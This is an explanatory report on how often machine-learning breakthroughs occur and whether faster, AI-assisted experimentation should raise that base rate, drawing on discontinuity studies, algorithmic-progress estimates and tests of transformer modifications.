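# Base rates of research breakthroughs and the role of iteration speed in AI research

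## The question, and how machine-learning experiments work

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases or periods, before accounting for anything special about the present case. To estimate how long the next research breakthrough will take, people who forecast AI progress start with how often a new idea has lifted progress clearly above its earlier trend. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by adjusting themselves to data, advances largely through experiments, and AI tools now write much of the code for them. Some forecasters therefore argue that if researchers can test more ideas per month than they used to, the historical rate is too low and should be raised accordingly.

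In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined a forecast by the AI company Anthropic that systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this a chance of about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above several existing trends. One of those trends was the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. A large algorithmic breakthrough (a much better method) could break such a trend, but Greenblatt thought these came "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". He offered this figure as an impression, without a list of cases, and limited it to breakthroughs that bear on automating software engineering. He also pointed out that the existing trend already includes some substantial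 advances, so only something bigger would count.

One reader replied with a way to update the figure. The commenter thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would require at least one more fundamental breakthrough, and had in mind a large gain in how well a system learns from limited data. To estimate the wait, the commenter wanted to know how many novel experiments each researcher runs per month. The calculation starts from one breakthrough per ten years, which the commenter took to be the rate at the research effort of 2010 to 2020, and raises that rate to account for the growth in the number of researchers since then and the extra experiments that language models make possible. If the rate improved gradually over the following five years, the commenter reckoned, the next breakthrough should arrive in 4 to 6 years rather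 than 8 to 12, which implies roughly a doubling of the rate. The commenter acknowledged having no measurements to put into the calculation.

The number means different things in the post and the reply. Greenblatt was counting jumps in the automation of software engineering, while the commenter was counting conceptual advances in learning, which may well occur at a different rate. Greenblatt also didn't tie his figure to a particular amount of research. The commenter added the 2010 to 2020 baseline, which turns a rate per year into a rate per unit of effort.

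Greenblatt, however, wrote in a footnote to the Redwood Research post that massive, above-trend breakthroughs should become rarer as the field grows, because of the law of large numbers. When many independent contributions add up, their total fluctuates less, relative to its size, than any one of them does. More research can therefore speed up the trend while making departures from it less common. But he added that research progress may be heavy-tailed, with a few very large results making up much of the total, in which case a single result can still stand out from a large field.

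### The five premises

Stripped of its adjustments, the argument is one multiplication:

breakthroughs per year = researchers × experiments per researcher per year × chance that an experiment produces a breakthrough that people recognise

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose 1,000 researchers each ran 24 novel experiments a year, and one breakthrough came per decade. That makes one breakthrough per 240,000 experiments. If the same researchers now run 48 experiments a year each, and nothing else changes, they get through 240,000 in five years. The shorter wait follows only if five premises hold:

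1. Past breakthroughs give a usable base rate.
2. The rate of breakthroughs is proportional to the number of experiments.
3. Faster work yields proportionally more experiments.
4. Researchers recognise real successes when they occur.
5. The added experiments are as good as the old ones.

A once-a-decade event leaves very few cases to count, which makes its base rate hard to estimate. The commenter used an argument from biology to support the claim that more experiments will keep producing useful results. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithms by something close to a random walk and kept whatever worked. It probably sampled a small part of what exists, so deliberate researchers should find plenty more. This is a decent reason to think that undiscovered methods exist, but it gives little indication of how many attempts each one takes to find, and evolution made a great many attempts.

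Greenblatt was most doubtful about the step from faster work to more experiments. He estimated that AI tools that made engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only around 70%, because engineering is one input among several. A success also goes uncounted if the test is too noisy or too small to reveal it.

The commenter discounted the work of newer researchers, expecting many of them to be less inspired and less experienced, to go over known ground, and to design weaker experiments, but said that AI help with research design might make up for some of this. The discount applies only to added people. The extra experiments that an established researcher runs with AI help are still counted in full, and the argument depends on them. In the invented example, if the 24,000 additional experiments a year are half as likely to succeed as the original 24,000, the expected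 wait is 6.7 years instead of five.

The commenter had no figure for experiments per researcher at AI companies, but OpenAI has since published a partial one. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached the highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Fortune (2026) described this record as experiments per researcher, but OpenAI's measure excludes staff who run no experiments. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. However, OpenAI cautioned that its available compute (the computing work it can devote to training and experiments) had also grown significantly, so the effect of faster work can't be separated from that of more machines. The figure also doesn't measure how many experiments were novel, which is what the commenter had asked about.

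### One experiment from start to finish

In this report, an experiment is one test of one idea. Researchers train a model with a change, train the same model without it, and compare the two. They often call this an ablation. The examples below concern language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers (parameters) that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text.

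The unchanged model is the baseline. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts openly available models, describes how its team developed SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The playbook recommends starting from a design that already works. Alibaba's Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Thousands of earlier experiments have tested a standard design and revealed most of the ways it can fail. A new idea is also less likely to beat such a design, because many people have already improved it.

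The team tests every change to the baseline before adopting it. A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings some other benefit, such as lower memory use, without hurting performance beyond a set limit. Changes that pass go into the baseline, and the next candidate is tested against the new version. The components interact, so the order in which changes are tested can matter, and no team has the compute to try every combination.

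The usual score for comparing models during training is the loss. For each token in a text, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and compute its negative logarithm. The loss is the average of these values, and lower is better. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32a*, the software developer Giles Thomas (2026) listed "interventions" to try on a small language model and trained a baseline to judge them against. In an earlier test, training for longer had lowered the loss from 4.167 to 4.135. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, this means the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from about 1.55% to 1.60%.

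A difference of 0.032 could be due to chance, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a new seed gives a somewhat different model from the same recipe. Suppose that three baseline runs with different seeds ended at 4.150, 4.167 and 4.184. The spread would be 0.034, so a single run of the changed version at 4.135 would be weak evidence that the change made a difference. This spread among repeated runs is called the noise floor. Researchers can detect smaller differences by repeating both versions and comparing averages, but each repeat uses compute that could have tested another idea. Hugging Face asks for experiments to be both fast and reliable, and repeated runs make them more reliable but slower.

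A model can do well on its training text partly by memorising it, so researchers measure the loss on text they have held back. They usually hold back two portions. They use the first repeatedly to decide which changes to keep, and the score on it is called the validation score. They leave the second alone until the final judgement, and the score on it is called the test score. If someone tries fifty changes and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is probably partly luck. The test score is more reliable because it wasn't used to choose the change.

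Researchers first test most ideas on a small model or in a short run, because a full-size run is too expensive for an untested idea. The promising ones then need testing at larger scale, where some fail. Hugging Face's team found that good results from small experiments did not always hold at larger scale, and at one point it restarted a training run after 1 trillion tokens, equal to about a tenth of SmolLM3's full training.

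Loss is a poor unit for measuring improvements because a drop of 0.03 may be easy to get with one model but take a lot of compute with another. Researchers often convert the drop into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

- The old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss of 3.0, and the new method needs 50.
- The compute-equivalent gain is 100 / 50 = 2.

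The same conversion works for Thomas's model. If one of his interventions reached 4.135 without extra training, its compute-equivalent gain would be the compute of his longer run divided by that of the baseline. This gain is specific to the scale at which it was measured, and a method that doubles efficiency on a small model may do less, or nothing, on a large one.

### Where the hours go

Suppose a researcher wants to add more scientific papers to a model's training text. The idea seems likely to work because papers are dense with knowledge. The table follows this change through the six phases OpenAI uses to classify its own research work, which it borrowed from the research institute Epoch AI. The hours are invented, for a small experiment at a well-equipped laboratory. The last column shows the same cycle if an AI assistant makes the building phase three times faster.

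| Phase | What happens | Hours | Hours with faster building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose this idea over others | 1 | 1 |
| Design | Fix the share of papers, the model size and the scores to compare | 2 | 2 |
| Build | Clean the papers, mix the data, write and debug the code | 9 | 3 |
| Run | Train six small models side by side: three seeds with the change, three without | 24 | 24 |
| Analyse | Compare the losses with the noise floor and look for errors | 3 | 3 |
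| Communicate | Report the result and agree on what to try next | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 34 |

In this case the change would probably not help. According to Hugging Face, adding such papers does not reliably produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, apparently because the writing is so specialised and so unlike the general text from which models learn best. The researcher might try a smaller share or drop the idea. Either decision completes one iteration, in which somebody has proposed a change, implemented it, run the experiment, judged the result and decided what to do next.

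The threefold figure comes from an informal report in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, where the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt passed on one person's estimate that AI assistants had tripled the speed of writing code. The same person said that waiting for experiments to run had become the bottleneck, and Steinhardt agreed that algorithmic progress itself had not tripled. The table shows why. The speedup saves six of the 40 hours in a cycle, so a researcher who runs cycles one after another completes about 18% more of them. A researcher who starts other experiments during the 24 hours of training gains more. Hands-on work per experiment falls from 16 hours to 10, which allows 60% more experiments if machines are free to run them. In this example, iteration speed, the pace at which one cycle follows another, rises much less than experiment throughput, the number of experiments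 completed per month.

OpenAI's records show that research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent output in its research organisation in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Steinhardt did not think more automation would obviously remove the wait in the middle of the cycle, at least until AI systems pick better experiments than people do.

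## How often large breakthroughs happen in machine learning

Greenblatt guesses that a breakthrough happens about once every ten years. Systematic counts range from one in a thousand years to several in a decade, mainly because the people counting mean different things by "breakthrough".

Whether the transformer counts as a large breakthrough depends on the definition. Google researchers introduced this neural network design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. It was worth about two years of earlier progress, which is not much by that measure. Its share of all the gains in training efficiency over roughly a decade was 20% in one estimate and 72% in another. Greenblatt had a third definition in mind, a visible break in the trend of what AI systems can do.

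### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps to judge how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

To measure a jump, the researchers extend the old trend and work out how many years early the new record arrived:

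size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years it is ahead of the old trend. Suppose a technology's performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the researchers judge that it clearly departs from any plausible continuation of the old trend.

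*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, 14 of them both large and robust. Ten events, each described in the paper, produced those 14. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor from 1987, but none are from computing. On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps per year, and such jumps supplied 14% of its total progress. This rate averages the separate rates for each trend, so a trend with a century of data counts as much as one with several millennia.

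Two of the case studies concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and drew wide attention to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier results. This comparison is weak because the trend covered just two years. The other case study, chess, has better data. The best program's rating rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace.

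The 0.001 is best read as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Measures of how well a technology does its main job were smoother, and general ability in AI is closer to those. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that AI Impacts sets aside cases where a measure rises from zero, since its formula would make any such step infinitely large. This biases the estimate downward, because an ability that no earlier system had would not be counted.

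A rate of 0.001 a year is one jump per thousand years, a hundredth of "once a decade". Most of the difference comes from the threshold, which is extremely demanding in a field that moves quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace:

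- Ten years of progress is 15 halvings, or a 33,000-fold gain in efficiency.
- A hundred years is 150 halvings, or a gain of more than 10^45.

No new training method could deliver the second figure, and the first is far larger than any gain on record. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of progress. AI Impacts' count excludes advances of that size, so it could be zero even if machine learning produced one every year.

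The rest of the difference comes from scope. AI Impacts' figure is for one trend, whereas a forecaster who says "once a decade" usually means anywhere in the field. If machine learning had 100 unrelated trends, each with a rate of 0.001 large jumps per year, the field would see one large jump per decade on average. Real trends in the field are closely related, so this is only an illustration.

### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

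The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one.

Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. That would be four in 50, which he rounded up to 10%. He measured from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later, and found an average wait of 88 years before the first big discontinuity, or roughly 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the guess of one third. For AI, he raised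 the numbers to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, but said he had no principled method for this.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that the two studies measured different stages of selection. AI Impacts had started with suggestions, dropped the unpromising ones after a quick look, and then gathered data on the rest. Its finding that 32% of trends contained a large robust jump applies to the candidates that remained. Sempere's fraction is the share of ordinary technologies that look promising after a quick look. Eight of his technologies had also been through AI Impacts' process, and three of those had large robust jumps.

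The researcher also pointed out that some entries on the list were very broad, such as robotics, and others very narrow, such as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it may well include a jump even if jumps are rare. If AI is one of the broad categories, the higher rate is the right one, but many of those jumps will be in subfields that hardly matter to a forecast of general ability. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of both broad and narrow categories, but 50 cases are too few to settle much.

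### Breaks in a capability trend

Greenblatt's standard is lower than AI Impacts' in one respect, since an advance equal to three or four years of progress could visibly break the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems complete. It is also harder to apply, because a large breakthrough may not appear as a sudden jump. In Redwood Research's post, he guessed that large breakthroughs tend to be smoothed out as researchers learn how best to use them. A new kind of training might need new data and a long period of scaling up, so the chart would show a few years of faster progress with no obvious jump.

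The historical record supports him. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, breakthroughs often begin a period of faster progress, and counting only the jumps will understate what they contributed.

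More spending can also change a trend. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest model released a few months earlier. Some observers considered it a discontinuity. Others replied that it performed about as well as researchers expected for a model of that size, so any surprise was that OpenAI was willing to pay for it. A base rate for new ideas should exclude such cases, because faster experiments would not have made them happen sooner.

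### Shares of the total efficiency gain

The remaining approach is to estimate the total gain in training efficiency and see how much of it came from a few changes. Ho and colleagues did this statistically, by fitting an equation to published results for 231 language models. The equation predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its year of publication. They took the effect of the year, after allowing for size and data, as their estimate of progress in methods. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that progress amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) is about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale because efficiency gains multiply.

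This equation is of little use for studying individual breakthroughs, since it assumes that methods improve at a steady exponential rate. Ho and colleagues warned that they had never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and that some methods may help more at larger scales.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, went looking for the gains by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the effects were small:

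- A newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17.
- A newer way of encoding the position of each word saved 1.44.
- A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, saved 1.67.
- A better method of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range saved 1.87.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the predecessor design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The mismatch makes the car worse than either the engine or the other parts would suggest, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates each part's importance.

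A gain of 7.9 is far short of 22,000, so the team looked for the rest by training models of different sizes and measuring how fast the loss fell as compute grew. Loss fell more steeply for transformers than for their predecessor in these tests, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time. At the measured slopes, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. Removing the later improvements from the transformer barely changed its slope.

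The team identified one other change whose value depends on scale, a new rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and recommended that both grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2.

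Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule is worth 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold. In logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 88%

The transformer alone accounts for 72%. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress is more punctuated than smooth, with rare design changes separated by long periods of refinement.

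The largest transformer trained for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had 29 million parameters, and the paper's 2023 figures come from extending the fitted lines by several orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objected to extrapolating so far from small experiments in the first version, and added that the work largely leaves out better data and post-training. The estimated total is fragile. It fell from more than 20,000-fold in the version Ho discussed to 6,930-fold in the conference listing and 3,360-fold in the latest revision. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

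The 88% figure is more robust, since the same two changes dominate under all these assumptions. But it covers only the gains that the team could reconstruct. If the true total was 22,000-fold and the missing part came from many small improvements, the share drops to just over 70%. Data could lower it further, because any gains that came from years of patient filtering can't be credited to a breakthrough. In small-scale tests, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that six years of improvements in training text contributed more than six years of improvements in model design. However, they called it naive to conclude that data engineering explains most of the era's progress.

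The transformer's share rises from 20% to 72% largely because the two teams treat scale differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that everyone adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, a method like Ho and colleagues' would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved them. Gundlach and colleagues credit that growth to the transformer. This seems better for estimating a base rate of ideas, but it means that the size of a breakthrough is unknown until someone has scaled it up.

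### Counting candidates since 2012

None of these studies lists every candidate, but together they supply most of one. AlexNet and the transformer are the obvious entries, and the Chinchilla correction belongs there on Gundlach and colleagues' evidence. Byrnes adds several more:

- Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, give roughly a twofold gain.
- Methods for handling long texts are probably very important, but he could not put a number on them.
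- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences between answers. It changed what models are useful for, and no efficiency figure captures that.
- Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Of the recent entries, reasoning models have the strongest claim to being a large breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times more pre-training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. Long reasoning helps most in these subjects, and the models cost more to run, so the average gain across all tasks may be smaller. At the pace that Ho and colleagues measured, a tenfold gain equals a little over two years of progress. Epoch AI's Anson Ho now guesses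 that software improves about tenfold every year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold, which would make the same gain equal to about one year of progress.

The number of breakthroughs depends on where in this list one draws the line, and whatever the line, there are few events above it. The standard way to express the resulting uncertainty is to treat breakthroughs as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If λ is the expected number per decade, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. Suppose someone has observed one event in ten years. The 95% interval runs between the two rates at which that observation would start to look like a fluke:

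- At λ = 0.025, the chance of seeing one or more events is only 2.5%.
- At λ = 5.6, the chance of seeing one or none is only 2.5%.

One event in a decade is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 400 years to one every 22 months. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next five years is 39% if the rate is exactly one per decade, 1% at the bottom of the interval, and 94% at the top. The commenter's adjustment for faster research roughly doubled the rate, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the starting figure, a factor of more than 200.

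The table applies the same calculation to the 15 years from 2012 to 2026.

| What counts | Events | Rate per decade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump worth 100 years of earlier progress | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2.5 |
| An efficiency gain of about tenfold or more (transformer, reasoning models) | 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| A gain of about twofold or more (also Chinchilla and mixture of experts) | 4 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 6.8 |
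| All seven candidates | 7 | 4.7 | 1.9 to 9.6 |

Greenblatt's "every 10 years" is consistent with the second row. The transformer qualifies for that row only at its large-scale value. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 would leave it just short and halve the rate. The intervals also understate the uncertainty because they don't account for errors in the list itself. People compiled it with hindsight and may have forgotten advances now taken for granted, and companies don't publish everything they find. Byrnes quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and "every once in a while" tenfold. Byrnes suspects that some of these are gains from new hardware, counted twice.

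A longer history would narrow the interval. Three events in 30 years, for example, would give 0.2 to 2.9 per decade. But the field had far fewer researchers and much less compute in the 1990s, so its rate then is probably a poor guide to the present one.

### Whether a larger field has fewer trend breaks

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, but Greenblatt's averaging argument implies that trend breaks should become rarer as the field grows. Suppose a field makes n independent advances a year, and each adds an average amount m to progress, with a standard deviation of s. The yearly total averages nm, with a standard deviation of s√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The standard deviation is therefore s / (m√n) as a fraction of the average total. If a field grows from 100 advances a year to 10,000, its yearly fluctuations become a tenth as large relative to its progress,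 and it rarely departs from its trend.

This works if no single advance is enormous compared with the rest. In a heavy-tailed field some are. A common model is a power law, in which the chance that an advance exceeds size x is proportional to x^−a, and a smaller a means more giants. Take a = 1.5, and suppose that ten advances a year are big enough to stand out. Now double the research:

- Twice as many advances exceed the old size, so there are 20.
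- Ordinary progress is also twice as fast, so an advance must be twice as big to stand out. The chance of that is lower by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8.
- The number that stand out is 20 / 2.8, or about seven.

The commenter and Greenblatt can therefore both be right. Doubling the research doubles the number of discoveries of a given size, as the commenter assumed, but reduces the number that break the trend, as Greenblatt expected. If a is below 1, the number that break the trend rises instead, because the largest discoveries are then so large that they dominate the total however many small advances there are.

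Nobody has measured how heavy-tailed the gains from machine learning research are, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The transformer accounts for 72% of a decade's gains, which suggests a very heavy tail, but much of that 72% accumulated gradually as companies trained larger transformers. At a fixed scale, small steps can also add up to large gains. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach examined a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. He estimated that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, and most records in the contest's medium-sized category beat the previous one by a modest factor. He took this as support for the view that a few great algorithms drive progress, since the small steps alone produced slower growth than estimates for the whole field. But the contest fixes the size of the model, so it could not have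 revealed a method whose advantage grows with scale.

Averaging also requires the advances to be independent, and the ablations suggest that they aren't. The combined gain is 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from the separate gains, so many of the improvements partly overlap. A field with thousands of overlapping advances behaves like a field with far fewer independent advances, so it averages out less than its size would suggest.

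The historical data are too thin to settle whether breakthroughs have changed the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues split the period they studied at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the pace before and after each split. Only the split at 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. They did not take this as strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and noted that they could not detect smaller changes with their data.

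## How often a single new idea works when it is tested

Breakthroughs are too rare to estimate how often an experiment produces one, but smaller improvements are common enough to count. In a careful 2026 test of published ideas for improving the transformer, two of 19 clearly beat the standard design, and one of those two failed to train at a larger size. Other projects report success rates from below 1% to nearly 80%. Much of that spread comes from whether projects count every idea they generate or only the ones they test, and whether they accept any gain or require it to hold up in a second test.

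### Nineteen changes under equal conditions

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested 19 changes to the transformer. (The paper counts 20 methods because it includes the unchanged baseline.) Other teams had proposed these changes between 2020 and 2026, nearly always claiming that they improved on a standard model. Ten of the changes alter attention, the step that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. The other nine alter other parts of each layer or the connections between layers.

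Every model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. One run took about 16 hours on eight AI chips. The team tested each trained model on 12 downstream tasks, such as answering science questions or predicting the last word of a passage, and averaged the scores.

To find the noise floor, they trained the baseline with three different seeds. The runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. They expressed every other result as a distance from that mean:

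z = (score with the change − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

The best change, Softpick, gives an earlier token no weight if its attention weight would otherwise be below average. It scored 49.22%, so its z was 0.93 / 0.208 = 4.5.

Researchers often treat a z above 2 or below −2 as significant, because chance alone produces one that far from zero only about 5% of the time. But if all 19 changes were useless, the chance of at least one passing a 5% test would still be 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each change needed a result that chance alone would produce only 0.26% of the time.

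| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Better, and passes the corrected threshold | 2 |
| Better by more than two standard deviations, but fails the corrected threshold | 4 |
| Within the noise | 7 |
| Worse by more than two standard deviations, but fails the corrected threshold | 1 |
| Worse, and passes the corrected threshold | 5 |

The success rate was 11% by the strict standard and 32% by the loose one. Harmful changes were as common as helpful ones, and some of the harms were far larger than the largest benefit.

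HybridNorm, the other change to pass, rearranges the steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. At 3 billion parameters its training collapsed with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Earlier research had found that this kind of arrangement becomes unstable in deep networks, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Softpick trained normally and stayed ahead of the baseline, so one of the 19 changes, or 5%, passed both tests.

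That probably undercounts the changes that help at all. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 of the 19 at the larger size, and three of them collapsed. Two others did badly, as they had in the smaller model. The remaining seven all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although two of them had been within the noise in the smaller model. One of those two came first, while Softpick fell to sixth.

The team ran the larger baseline only once, so an unusually bad run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. But even the smallest improvement over the baseline is more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion parameters. Unless results vary much more between runs for larger models, most of the seven probably do help a little. The small test was a good way to separate helpful changes from harmful ones, but not to rank the helpful ones.

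### Similar loss, much worse results

Two of the worst changes looked much less harmful when judged by loss. Sigmoid Attention's final loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average score on the 12 tasks fell by 16 points. SSMax's final loss was 3.0% above the baseline's, and its score fell by 6 points. Both change the softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. A third failure, AttnRes, also scored 6 points lower, but its loss was 13% higher, so the failure was clear from the loss too.

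Sigmoid Attention and SSMax raised the loss by roughly 0.06 to 0.08, whereas two baseline runs on different hardware differed by only 0.015. Zhao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they argue that a ranking by loss would have put both changes near the baseline. A researcher who looked only at the loss would probably still have rejected both, but would have badly underestimated the damage. Since a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in ability, a small fall in loss is also weak evidence that a model has become more useful.

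### Whether the test was fair

Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 changes to cover the main parts of the transformer, not at random, and required each to have at least one published evaluation on a model with half a billion parameters or more. Every change had therefore already looked promising to someone. A researcher's untested ideas haven't been filtered this way and presumably succeed less often. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusion to these 19 changes.

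A more serious objection is that the team did not tune the training settings for each method. They had a good reason, since extra tuning gives a method an unfair advantage over the others. But shared settings are also unfair when they suit the baseline. HybridNorm might have trained at the larger size with a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns), and Zhao and colleagues accept that the methods that collapsed might have worked with different settings.

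Some ideas may also have failed because the team tested simplified versions of them. The team left out part of the original HyperConnections design because their shared code could not support it. HyperConnections lost 2 points in this test, although its inventors reported good results in a far larger model.

Three runs are very few for estimating a noise floor. The paper is inconsistent about whether the seeds changed the order of the training data. If the order stayed the same, the true variation is probably larger than 0.208 points, and the borderline results are less reliable. Only Softpick and one other change, QK-Norm, had three runs of their own at 1.2 billion parameters.

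### The same result five years earlier

The Tencent study updates an earlier one from Google. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to a model with 223 million parameters and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. Zhao and colleagues say about five did.

The success rate depends on what counts as a separate idea. Of the 51 variants in the 2021 results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline, and eight (16%) beat it by more than 0.02. Those eight represent only a few distinct ideas. Five are versions of the gated linear unit, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part's output passes through. The other three use about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

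Narang and colleagues also examined the objection about tuning by trying 25 combinations of settings for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They tested only one method this way, so tuning might still have let other methods beat the baseline. To check for programming errors, they asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

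The team's preferred explanation was that many gains depend on details of the code used to first measure them. Several of the successful changes came from the codebase the team used for its tests. An idea can therefore work in the laboratory that invents it but fail in others, so success rates within a laboratory are higher than the rates at which ideas spread.

Whether an idea works also depends on what the baseline already contains. The Tencent baseline included SwiGLU, a gated linear unit, and RMSNorm, a simpler method of keeping numbers in range. Both had beaten the 2021 baseline. GeGLU, a similar unit to SwiGLU, had also done well in 2021, but it made no measurable difference in the Tencent study because it was replacing SwiGLU, which was almost as good.

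### Seven hundred experiments in two days

AI agents can now run many more tests than either team did, if each test is small. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, set a coding agent to improve how a small language model trains and left it running for two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Together, the 20 changes reduced the training time of a larger model by 11%.

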